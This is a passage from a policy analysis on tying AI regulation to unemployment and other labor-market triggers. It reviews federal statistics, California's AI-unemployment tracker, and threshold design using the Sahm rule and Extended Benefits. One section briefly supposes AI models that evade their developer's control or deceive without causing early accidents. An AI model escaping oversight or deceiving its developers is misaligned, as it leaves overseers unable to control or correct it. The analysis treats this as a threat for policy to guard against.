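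No one knows what level would be dangerous, either. The paper's questions for research include the tipping points beyond which people can no longer recover their influence. A drafter who chose 50 percent for labor's share would be guessing, and if the loss is as hard to reverse as the paper suggests, a threshold set too low could make the trigger fire too late to be useful.

The suggested obligations include human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits like these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces output, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't.

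Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. Societies also notice what is happening, organize and fight back, which can slow or reverse a trend. History supports this objection, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail this time, since a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early.

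A trigger would be the kind of corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing, but it would work only if it fired while voters and workers still had enough power to enforce it.

### Catching dangerous capability

The remaining purpose, which motivates if-then commitments, is to detect models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or that could escape their developer's control. Jobs data are poorly suited to this purpose because of when they change.

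Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, separate three stages in the arrival of a capability:

- **Capability:** an AI system that can do the thing exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** companies build the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
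- **Societal transformation:** the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

Employment figures belong to the last stage. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity. The gaps can be much shorter for software, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

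The argument that jobs data cannot catch dangerous capability alone runs as follows:

1. A dangerous capability can do serious harm as soon as someone can misuse it, or as soon as the model itself can act on it.
2. A model can have such a capability before employers have widely adopted it.
3. A model can have it before release, when no outside employer could have adopted it at all.
4. Even after wide adoption, the capability may not replace anybody's job.
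5. Jobs data change only when AI affects employment, hiring or pay on a large enough scale to measure.
6. Therefore a dangerous capability can exist, and do serious harm, while jobs data show nothing unusual.

The third premise is compatible with the first because an unreleased model can be dangerous even though the public can't use it. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, and a model that can evade control endangers its developer before anyone else.

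The fourth premise is clearest for biological weapons, because no ordinary employer pays people to make them. It is less clear for cyberattacks, because companies pay specialists to break into their systems and find weaknesses. A model that could attack well might replace some of them. Even so, if 100,000 of these specialists lost their jobs and found no other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.06 percentage points.

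#### Real work as a test

The best reply is that real work is a harder test than a benchmark, the standard set of questions or tasks developers use to compare models. This is also the reason for treating lost work as evidence. Sarma and colleagues accept that laboratory tests may not settle whether a model has the broad, practical capabilities that cause the most concern. They add that a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders only if it also overcomes practical obstacles.

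This reply shows that jobs data are useful evidence, but it doesn't refute the argument's conclusion. If AI displaced workers across many occupations, that would be good evidence that models could plan and carry out long tasks, and regulators would have reason to check what else the models could do. Steady employment is much weaker evidence that models are safe, because there are many ways a dangerous model could leave employment unchanged. Job losses could therefore reasonably trigger additional safeguards or a new round of testing, but an absence of job losses should never be a reason to relax safeguards.

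The kind of work matters as well. An AI system that replaces purchasing staff has shown persistence and judgment, but it hasn't shown that it can teach a novice to grow a virus. Direct evidence would require a test of that skill or a similar one.

#### RAND's advice on matching triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend tying each policy to the stage that matters for it. Safety and security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, so governments need access to models before release and people who can test them then. Workforce policies can respond to observed effects, such as job displacement and changes in pay, so that officials can adjust the response to the size of the problem.

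The advice to wait for observed effects comes with a warning. Waiting works if disruption takes years, but AI could automate a wide range of office work quickly, and retraining doesn't help much if there are few new jobs to train for. Governments also need years to set aside money, expand training programs and create benefits that workers can take from job to job. So a workforce trigger should activate a system that already exists. If governments start designing one only after unemployment has passed the threshold, the first people to lose their jobs will get little from it.

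Sarma and colleagues are also wary of automatic "trip wires." They note that AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy dramatically. They say this is partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance, since people disagree about what a milestone means even after AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

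The same history could support the opposite conclusion. If governments tend to let milestones pass without acting, a commitment made beforehand may be the only thing that gets them to act. The RAND report partly allows for this by also calling for explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. A trigger that requires a review by a fixed date is a reasonable compromise where the right obligation is unclear. For unemployment benefits, where the right response is well understood, there is less reason to wait for a review.

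### Using unrest to win a ban

Job loss could also affect AI safety by creating political pressure, apart from any evidence it provides about what models can do. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unrest over rapid job loss to win an international ban on research into powerful AI. The ban could be anything from a temporary pause to a permanent prohibition.

Their proposal is a response to three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argued that preventing small AI accidents might make people complacent and a ban less likely, and who would instead let accidents happen and use them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a small accident is easy to dismiss as a technical glitch, a huge one may come too late, and a deceptive model may cause no early accidents. Mass job loss, they argue, is harder to dismiss. It would also bring in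 unions, and perhaps owners of smaller businesses, who have little interest in AI safety today but could coordinate across borders.

The plan works only if the job losses come fast. If they are gradual, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable implication that their strategy might, in the short run, mean opposing labor protections, taxes on AI deployment, and a basic income. By that reasoning, a trigger like Casar's could do harm, because the tax and the public jobs would relieve some of the anger the strategy depends on.

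The strategy is ethically troubling because it would let people suffer, or even help to make them suffer, for a ban that might never come and might turn out to be unnecessary. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it is "ethically dubious," but they consider it better than allowing accidents, because societies generally let companies replace workers with machines if they give proper notice. That defense is weak, because even if a company is entitled to automate a warehouse, it doesn't follow that activists may block the workers' benefits to keep them angry.

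There are practical difficulties too, and the philosophers are frank about them:

- Mass unemployment could increase other dangers. More skilled people might become willing to misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who won't cooperate on a ban, and rising tensions could make war more likely.
- The strategy needs some activists to speed up automation while others organize the workers it hurts. If the public found out, the organizers would lose their credibility.
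- A successful labor movement might also stigmatize or ban research on making AI safe, on the grounds that it leads to systems that replace workers.

The objection that matters most for a jobs trigger is that the unrest might come too late, after models have become dangerous. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need enormous investment and investors will expect profitable products along the way, so rapid automation should come before the most dangerous models. Their answer depends on profitable products displacing workers on a large scale. AI was already widely used in late 2026, but American layoffs had not increased. Developers may be able to earn a great deal from products that mostly help people do their existing jobs, and spend the money on much more capable models.

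Sterri and Skjelbred's stronger point is that if research continues while a law holds back deployment, capable models will accumulate and the temptation to use them will grow. When the law lapses, employers could adopt several years of progress at once, with more sudden job losses and less experience of how the models behave. The same concern applies to any limit on the pace of displacement that binds deployers but not developers.

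Public anger may also build before the labor statistics change. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe a technology will do to them, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Workers could therefore demand a ban while unemployment was still 4 percent, or accept 8 percent if they thought the jobs would come back.

Writing a trigger into law could be a more open way to pursue a pause, and nobody would have to make the job losses worse or hide what they were doing. The trigger would still come too late for any dangerous model that arrived before the job losses.

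### Matching purpose, indicator and obligation

| Purpose | Suitable indicator | Suitable obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit displacement | Employment, hiring and unemployment, considered together with how well the safety net works | Taxes and subsidies that favor AI that helps workers; limits on the pace of replacement, giving way to income support if the demand for labor keeps falling |
| Keep people's influence | Labor's share of income, along with AI's share of output and the share of major decisions that AI makes | Human oversight of critical decisions; restrictions on AI ownership of assets; taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation |
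| Catch dangerous capability | Capability evaluations before release, with broad job losses as supporting evidence | Safeguards, tighter security or a pause when evaluations call for them; a new round of testing when job losses spread |

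## Choosing the data and working out how late it would speak

Jobs data tend to be either quick or detailed. Officials count new claims for unemployment benefits every week, but the national figures don't give claimants' occupations, and the most detailed survey of occupations comes out only once a year. The table compares ten sources a drafter could use. The delays in it are counted from the end of the period the data describe.

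| Source | What it counts | Size | Frequency | Delay | Revisions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | People with jobs, looking for jobs, or neither | 60,000 eligible households | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Yearly, for seasonal adjustment | Yes, but few people in each |
| Payroll survey | Jobs, hours and pay | 119,000 businesses and agencies | Monthly | About 3 weeks | In each of the next two months, then yearly | No, industries only |
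| Openings and turnover survey | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs | 21,000 establishments | Monthly | About 5 weeks | The next month, then yearly | No, industries only |
| Quarterly census | Jobs and pay in employers' tax records | About 97% of jobs | Quarterly | About 5 months | In later quarters | No, industries and counties |
| Occupational wage survey | Jobs and pay by occupation | 1.1 million establishments over three years | Yearly | 11 to 12 months | Rarely | More than 800 |
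| Unemployment insurance claims | People applying for benefits | Every claim | Weekly | About 5 days | The next week | Not nationally, but California has them |
| Census Bureau's business survey | Businesses that use AI | About 1.2 million businesses | Every two weeks | A few weeks | Not routinely | No |
| Private payroll records | Employees of a payroll company's clients | Millions of workers | Monthly | Weeks | Up to the company | Yes, from job titles |
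| Online job postings | Advertised jobs and pay | Whatever employers post | Daily or weekly | Days | Up to the company | Yes, from job titles |
| AI companies' usage data | Tasks that people give a model | One company's users | Irregular | Weeks to months | Up to the company | Yes, by matching tasks to jobs |

### Government surveys

Most existing proposals rely on the household survey because it produces the unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers ask about the week of each month that includes the 12th, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the results about three weeks later. Anything that happens just after the survey week doesn't show up until the next month's results. In GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, one expert pointed out that businesses began closing for the pandemic in March 2020, but the jobs report did not fully capture the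 closures until May.

A trigger that uses this survey should be based on a rate rather than a number of people. BLS found that the survey had understated the 2024 population by 2.9 million, probably because the Census Bureau's projections had missed recent immigration. The error lowered the count of employed people but had little effect on the unemployment rate.

The payroll survey reaches many more workers, but its first results are provisional. Manning and Mance report in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that employers usually have only 9 to 16 days to respond before BLS prepares the first estimate. BLS then revises the figures as late responses and tax records arrive. GAO traced the revisions to the July 2023 figure. BLS first estimated that employers had added 187,000 jobs, and over the next 18 months it changed this to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000, and finally 148,000.

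Suppose a trigger fired whenever monthly job growth was below 150,000. The first estimate for July 2023 would not have set it off, and the estimate for that month was not revised below the threshold until February 2025. A rule therefore has to specify which version of the estimate counts. The first version is timely, while the last is more accurate but may arrive too late to use. Revisions can also be large in ordinary times. In December 2026, BLS lowered its job growth estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

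New businesses cause a longer delay. BLS learns about them from tax records, which take seven to nine months to reach the list it samples from. It needs at least a year to begin collecting data from the businesses themselves, and until then it estimates their employment from past patterns. If AI lets new companies start with far fewer employees than before, BLS could overstate job growth until it corrects its figures using the tax records.

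The payroll survey also measures pay, which can weaken while unemployment stays low. Rainey reported that hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose about 3.7 percent. A trigger based on wages after inflation would have registered a decline while unemployment was only 4.0 percent.

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey is the most direct official source for detecting a hiring freeze, because it counts hires. Its sample is small, about 21,000 establishments according to BLS, and it breaks down hires by industry, not by occupation or age. If hospitals stopped hiring receptionists and hired more nurses, total hires in health care might not change.

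The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages is far more complete, since nearly all employers have to file the unemployment insurance tax records behind it. It is also much slower, and BLS didn't publish the figures for January to March 2026 until August 28. BLS also uses these records to correct the payroll survey once a year. The final correction for March 2026 is due in February 2027, according to the July jobs report (BLS, 2026).

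The best official counts by occupation come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey. It covers over 800 occupations, according to the Colorado Office of Labor Market Information's *Annual Occupational Employment and Wage Data Released for 2025* (2026). BLS published the May 2024 results in April 2025, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025). Each estimate draws on a sample of 1.1 million establishments that BLS collects over three years, so a sudden fall in the number of translators might show up only partly at first. The survey suits a yearly check on which occupations are shrinking, but it is too slow to start benefits for people who have just lost their jobs.

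### What O*NET describes and what an exposure score means

None of the quick official sources shows whether people are losing work that AI can do. Researchers therefore sort occupations by their exposure to AI, usually starting with O*NET, a Department of Labor database of the tasks, skills and knowledge that more than 900 occupations require.

Most of the database's information comes from workers. The researchers who run it sample employers, then ask employees in a given occupation how important each task is and how often they do it. For occupations with too few workers to survey, they consult experts instead. They update roughly 100 occupations a year, so some descriptions are several years old. An older task list for paralegals, for example, would not include checking a contract that AI had drafted.

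To turn a task list into a score, someone has to judge what AI could do with each task. In a widely used method from OpenAI and academic researchers, the test is whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. A task gets full credit if the model could do this alone and half credit if it would also need extra software. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

Exposure = (A + B/2) / N

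A is the number of tasks for which the model alone is enough, B is the number that also need extra software, and N is the total number of tasks.

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks. A model could speed up three on its own and four with extra software, but it could not help much with the other three. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the score is (3 + 2)/10, or 0.50. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.49 or more as high exposure, so the bookkeeper's job would qualify. If AI could not help with one of the four software tasks after all, the score would fall to 0.45 and the job would count as moderately exposed.

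This calculation does not count people who have lost work. If AI can halve the time a bookkeeper spends on invoices, the employer might cut staff, take on more clients, or ask the bookkeeper to look for errors that nobody previously had time to find. The employer also might not have bought the software.

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction about its own score, which measures how much of the wage value of American work lies in skills that AI can perform. The score is 11.7 percent for administrative, financial and professional tasks, about five times the figure for the computing and technology work where AI use is most visible. The paper compares the index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen, and states that the index does not predict job losses or how fast companies will adopt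 AI. Treating 11.7 percent of wage value as 11.7 percent of the paper's 151 million workers would wrongly count nearly 18 million people as displaced.

Exposure scores can also rise when a better model comes out, even if no employer has started using it. A trigger based on exposure alone would therefore be a capability trigger, and a cruder one than a direct test of the model. Exposure is more useful for sorting data on real job losses.

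### California's tracker

California was the first state to link unemployment claims to AI exposure. California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026) announced the California AI-Unemployment Tracker on June 25. The lab, a research institute at the University of California, built the tracker with the state agency that pays unemployment benefits.

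People who file for benefits choose their last occupation from a list. Researchers match that occupation to two exposure scores and sort the claims into high, moderate and low exposure, counting the top quarter of scores as high. One score uses the time-saving test described above. The other uses data on how often people give an occupation's tasks to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. High exposure starts at 0.49 on the first scale but at only 0.107 on the second, so "high" means something quite different on each.

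By the end of May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations. These occupations produced 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3 percent in 2023–2025, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the share.

Claims did rise in some groups. Highly exposed workers with a bachelor's degree filed about 13,000 claims a month when ChatGPT came out, more than 22,000 in July 2023, and still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than half and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

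AI may not be the main reason for the increase. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants began rising several months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues think these layoffs explain much of the increase in 2023, but find it harder to explain why claims were still high in 2026.

They also checked whether the tracker would register AI layoffs. They chose six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Together, these employers' workers normally filed about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the people affected filed within ten weeks.

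That test used the kind of job loss that claims data capture best. A hiring freeze produces no claims because nobody loses a job. Graduates who have never worked usually don't qualify for benefits, and neither do most freelancers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 BLS finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. It also notes that claims in 2026 were not increasing with unemployment. The 58 percent figure is probably higher because people laid off in a large, public round soon find out that they can claim.

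The California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) describes the tracker as a way to see where workers may need retraining or help finding a job. California has not presented it as a trigger, but it is still the closest thing to a ready-made indicator for AI layoffs. The June report included claims through May 30, so the delay was less than a month.

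### Private payrolls, job postings and AI use

Payroll companies' records are detailed and available quickly. The Canaries Dashboard, from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research, draws on companies that use ADP to pay their staff, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*. Unlike unemployment claims, payroll records can reveal a hiring freeze, because the number of young employees in an occupation falls even if nobody is laid off.

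The dashboard follows the same companies for five years, so a new client joining ADP doesn't look like a burst of hiring. But it leaves out companies that opened more recently, which may rely on AI the most.

Job postings give an even earlier signal. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, finds that growth in advertised pay runs about seven months ahead of the Employment Cost Index, an official measure of what employers pay. That lead would be valuable for a wage trigger. The number of postings is harder to interpret, because one posting can cover many vacancies and employers sometimes leave postings up when they aren't hiring.

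AI companies can observe adoption before any employer changes its staffing. But Claude's users are disproportionately in technology jobs, as Hyman and colleagues acknowledge, and Anthropic cannot see what people do with other companies' models. Heavy use also doesn't mean that anyone has lost work.

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey gives a broader view of adoption because it asks businesses in every industry whether they use AI. But a company where one person uses a chatbot for emails gives the same answer as a company that has automated its accounts department.

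A legislature should hesitate to make a legal duty depend on private data alone, because a company could stop publishing the figures or change how it calculates them. Official statistics are safer in that respect but have other problems.

### The condition of the official statistics

Response rates to government surveys fell between 2015 and 2025, from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for the payroll survey, according to GAO. Studies of the household survey through 2021 found that lower response rates had caused little bias in the unemployment rate, but GAO knew of none that had examined later years.

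Falling response rates also make changes in the household survey take longer to confirm. Twenty years ago, a rise of 0.18 percentage points in the unemployment rate was statistically significant in a single month. BLS now needs two months of data to reach the same confidence, according to its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, and BLS prints a dash in its tables for that month. A trigger that used a three-month average would have lacked a month of data for three averages in a row, the last covering October to December. The law would have to state whether to average the other two months, use an older figure, or wait. Otherwise, officials and the companies facing the obligation could argue about whether the trigger had fired.

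The shutdown's effects outlasted the missing month. The household survey's response rate was 64 percent that November, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. The Atlanta Fed's *More than Missing Data* (2026) found that households seemed less willing to take part after the shutdown, though the rate had already fallen from 90 percent in 2013 to 82 percent just before the pandemic. The quarterly census was also late, and its figures for April to June 2025 came out on December 19, as BLS's *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages* had announced.

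The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calculated that BLS's inflation-adjusted funding had fallen more than 20 percent from its 2010 peak. Staffing cuts have also hit BLS and the Census Bureau hard, and experts warned that the agencies could not quickly replace the lost expertise (Heckman, 2026, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*). By August, the senior Democrat on the House labor committee was pressing for a hearing on the losses and on unfilled leadership posts (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*).

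BLS also lost outside advice in 2025, when the Departments of Labor and Commerce abolished three committees of experts and data users that had advised it on changes to the jobs report. BLS told GAO it was not developing a plan to replace them because it lacked the resources. The American Economic Association's Committee on Economic Statistics can press for improvements but has no authority over BLS.

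#### Moving the household survey online

BLS and the Census Bureau hope that more people will respond if they can answer online. This carries a risk for any trigger that uses unemployment, because if people answer questions about job searches differently online than with an interviewer, the unemployment rate could move without any change in the labor market.

The agencies therefore propose to run a second survey of 45,000 households a month alongside the official one for about 18 months, so that they can measure the difference before they switch. They estimate the whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. GAO reported that they intended to introduce online responses in 2027, but that date will be hard to meet if they complete all 18 months of testing first. Officials have also warned that a funding shortage may cause delays.

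The cost looks modest beside one estimate of what reliable statistics are worth. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) puts the benefit of public trust in BLS's figures at about $25 for every $1 of the agency's budget, based on the rise in economic uncertainty after the president fired its commissioner in August 2025. That estimate covers trust in the statistics overall, so it does not imply that another $60 million would bring $1.5 billion in benefits.

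### What new laws would add

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would add questions about AI to federal surveys. The Labor Department would track how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The disclosures could arrive quickly, but a company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

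The bill would also require the department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The White House had already ordered one in its AI Action Plan, to study AI's effects on workers over the long term. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposes that the hub collect data and publish frequent analyses. The hub could put claims, payroll and survey data in one place, much as California has done for claims, but it could not make BLS publish sooner.

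A proposal made at the July 2026 Senate hearing on the bill may be more useful for a trigger. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, urged lawmakers to add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. This would give officials an almost complete count of filled jobs in each occupation. The count would fall even without layoffs if employers left posts empty when people retired or quit. The records would still take about five months to appear, so they would be better for confirming a trigger than for setting it off.

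Palagashvili also suggested linking businesses' answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages so that officials could compare companies that use AI with similar companies that don't. In *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, Lee, Soroushian and colleagues recommend improving the government's task database and occupation classifications, and following individual workers for many years. These changes would help researchers explain what had happened to displaced workers but would take years to produce results.

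### Adding up the delay

Suppose a developer releases a model that can do most of a common office job. Employers have to buy it, fit it into their work, and decide what to do about their staff. They may stop hiring first and lay people off later. Then enough people must lose work to raise the unemployment rate, BLS must publish the rate, the rate must satisfy any persistence rule, and the obligation must take effect. The delay is even longer if the developer had the model for some time before releasing it.

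ChatGPT, released in November 2022, provides a rough precedent for the early steps. According to figures that Hyman and colleagues cite, business adoption of AI rose from under 10 percent in 2022 to over 50 percent by February 2026, about 39 months after the release. The start of a hiring freeze is harder to date. Palagashvili told senators that part of the slowdown in hiring young workers may have begun before the major models came out.

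Layoffs have clearer dates. The six employers in California's test cut staff between March 2024 and April 2025, 16 to 29 months after ChatGPT's release. That period includes the time spent adopting AI and any hiring freeze, so the table treats the whole period as one step.

| Step | Shortest (months) | Longest (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to first AI-driven layoffs, including adoption and any hiring freeze | 16 | 29 | The six employers in California's test |
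| First layoffs to a clear rise in joblessness | 0 | More than 13 | No statewide rise in California claims by May 2026 |
| Rise to publication | 1 | 2 | Household survey schedule; pandemic closures in 2020 |
| Publication to satisfying the persistence rule | 2 | 7 | Three-month average; Schatz's two quarters |
| Trigger to obligation | 1 | 12 | Extended Benefits; the yearly tax in H.R. 10044 |
| **Total** | **20** | **More than 63** | |

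The zero in the second row is based on the assumption that many employers act at the same time. The longest time in that row runs from the last of the six layoffs, in April 2025, to the end of California's data.

For the fourth row, suppose unemployment rises to just above the threshold and stays there. A three-month average would take two more monthly reports to cross the threshold. If Schatz's rule required every month of two quarters to exceed 5.5 percent, it would take five more reports if the rise began in the first month of a quarter, and seven if it began in the second, because that quarter would not count.

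The delay in the last row depends on the obligation. Extended Benefits can begin within a month of the trigger, but a company that calculates its tax once a year might not start paying more for up to 12 months.

The total delay ranges from nearly two years to more than five. GovAI notes that some leading AI developers have warned of large effects on jobs within one to five years. If they are right, an obligation tied to one of the slowest triggers could start after much of the disruption had already happened.

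The first two rows are the least certain because they rely on one episode. ChatGPT was new to almost every employer in 2022, and the companies that cut staff later had better models. A company that already uses AI could receive a much more capable model as a routine update, so the next round of layoffs might follow a release within months. The last three rows would still add 4 to 21 months.

#### Which data would save the most time

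Using weekly unemployment claims would shorten the publication step from a month or two to about a week, saving several weeks at most. A drafter could save more time by changing the rule. Replacing a two-quarter requirement with a three-month average, and a yearly tax with a payment that starts within a month, would cut the longest total delay by 16 months.

Among measures of employment, private payroll records would probably give the earliest warning, because they can show a hiring freeze before any layoffs happen. In 2025, Chopra and colleagues cited payroll data showing a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. California's unemployment claims still showed no statewide rise in May 2026, at least five months later. This only suggests that payroll records give earlier warning of AI's effects, since something other than AI may have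 caused the decline.

AI companies' usage data would give an even earlier signal, but it would measure adoption rather than lost work. For a law that has to rely on official figures, monthly hires from the openings and turnover survey are the nearest substitute for payroll records. They would let a trigger respond to a general hiring freeze without waiting for layoffs, but a freeze confined to a few occupations could be too small to show in the total.

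## Setting the threshold: false alarms and misses

Any threshold will sometimes produce a false alarm, where the trigger fires although AI has displaced hardly anyone, or a miss, where it doesn't fire although AI has displaced a great many people. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely, so a drafter has to decide which error would do more harm.

GovAI sees the same dilemma for Congress, which could waste resources by overreacting to fears of job loss or leave workers without help by preparing too little. Some simple arithmetic makes the choice more definite. Let F be the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when:

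Probability that the event has happened > F / (F + M)

The trigger should fire once the probability passes 20 percent if a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, or 80 percent if a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss.

Nobody can measure F and M exactly, but they differ between obligations. If a false alarm adds 13 weeks of unemployment benefits, the money goes to people who are out of work anyway. Pausing AI development because of a false alarm could cost companies and their customers billions of dollars, and might discredit the rule before anyone needed it. A law with both obligations therefore needs a separate threshold for each.

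### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a trigger in 2019 so that the government could send out stimulus payments early in a recession. It uses the rise in unemployment from its recent low:

Sahm indicator = latest three-month average − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

The rule triggers when the indicator reaches 0.50 percentage points. It became popular because it would have detected every recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start, with almost no false alarms.

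It then fired in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment averaged 4.13 percent over May, June and July (4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent). The lowest average of the previous year was 3.60 percent, so the indicator was 0.53. On the day it fired, Sahm said she was "confident that we are not in a recession," according to AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024), a commentary from a conservative think tank.

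The rise in unemployment behind this false alarm was real. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) finds that the three-month increases in June and July 2024 were statistically significant, so sampling error doesn't explain them. Immigration is a likely reason, and Sahm had warned in November 2023 that it could push the rate up. New arrivals who are looking for work count as unemployed even if no employer has laid anyone off.

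AEI objects that several bills in Congress used the rule without this qualification and would have started paying out billions of dollars while the economy was strong. This is a fair criticism of a large stimulus program, but a weaker one of longer unemployment benefits, which cost little when few people are out of work.

### Why Extended Benefits starts late

Extended Benefits has tended to produce misses rather than false alarms. The national unemployment rate did not reach the program's 6.5 percent threshold until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, which simulated the program's performance from 1970 to 2005, concluded that its triggers did not work for extending benefits.

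States that have not adopted this optional threshold use the insured unemployment rate, which must be at least 5 percent and at least 120 percent of its average in the same 13 weeks of the two previous years. Most states can meet the optional threshold more easily, but only 12 had adopted it before 2009, according to *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman 2021). Congress then temporarily paid the full cost of the extra weeks, and 26 more states and the District of Columbia adopted the threshold. These late adoptions accounted for more than two-thirds of the people who started receiving Extended Benefits between 2008 and 2012.

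Congress also created a separate emergency program, which it had to keep renewing. Congdon and Vroman count 11 laws that extended it. The program lapsed three times in 2010 alone, once for seven weeks, and many claimants had to reapply when it restarted.

The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate bill S. 2312, 2025), Senator Wyden's earlier benefits bill, would fix most of these faults. It would lower the threshold to a three-month average of 5.5 percent and drop the look-back to earlier years. The new triggers would apply regardless of state law, so under them Alabama would have kept its extra weeks of benefits in the fall of 2020.

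The number of extra weeks would rise with unemployment:

| Three-month average, state or national | Extra weeks |
|---|---|
| 5.5% to under 6.5% | Up to 13 |
| 6.5% to under 7.5% | Up to 26 |
| 7.5% to under 8.5% | Up to 39 |
| 8.5% or more | Up to 52 |

These steps reduce the harm from errors near a threshold. If the published average is 6.4 percent when the true figure is 6.6, workers lose 13 weeks of possible benefits instead of all of them.

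The bill also contains a national trigger that uses the Sahm rule's formula but has a stricter test for turning off. The three-month average unemployment rate must have fallen for two months in a row, be below 5.5 percent, and be less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger turned on. Without that test, the trigger could turn off while unemployment was still high, because after a year the recent low used for comparison is high too. When any of the triggers turned off, people with weeks of benefits left could keep claiming for up to six months. BLS would have to state in every jobs report whether the national rise trigger was on.

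### Would automatic triggers have done better than Congress?

Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, compared possible triggers with what Congress did. They simulated individuals' employment status week by week from 1996 to 2019, grouping people by state. Each simulated person could be employed, temporarily laid off, unemployed with or without a right to benefits, or outside the labor force. The economists set the chances of moving between these statuses to match official data.

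They then applied 18 versions of an automatic trigger to the years 2001 to 2015. The versions combined three choices:

- **An early start:** a national Sahm rule that added 0, 26 or 52 weeks of benefits for six months.
- **Levels of unemployment:** one threshold at 6.5 percent, three thresholds up to 8.5 percent, or four starting at 5.5 percent.
- **The ending:** people either lost their remaining weeks when the trigger turned off or could keep some of them.

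For each version, the economists calculated how many weeks of long-term unemployment the benefits would cover. They also measured how weak the labor market was when people received those benefits, using the unemployment rate and the number of vacancies per unemployed worker.

The study found that adding the Sahm rule never directed benefits toward weaker labor markets, because the rule can trigger when unemployment is very low and has only started to rise. This drawback of starting early may be worth accepting for someone whose benefits run out at the beginning of a recession.

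Second, Congress's improvised extensions provided about as many weeks of benefits as common proposals for automatic triggers would have, and concentrated them in weaker labor markets. This is surprising, since economists usually expect Congress to act too late. But emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum number of extra weeks fell from 67 to zero. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues warn that Congress may not act as well in the future.

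Third, automatic triggers would cost almost no more than Congress has historically spent. The Congressional Budget Office measures a bill's cost against current law, which does not include extensions that Congress has yet to pass. An automatic trigger therefore looks expensive in its estimates even if it only replaces spending that would probably happen anyway.

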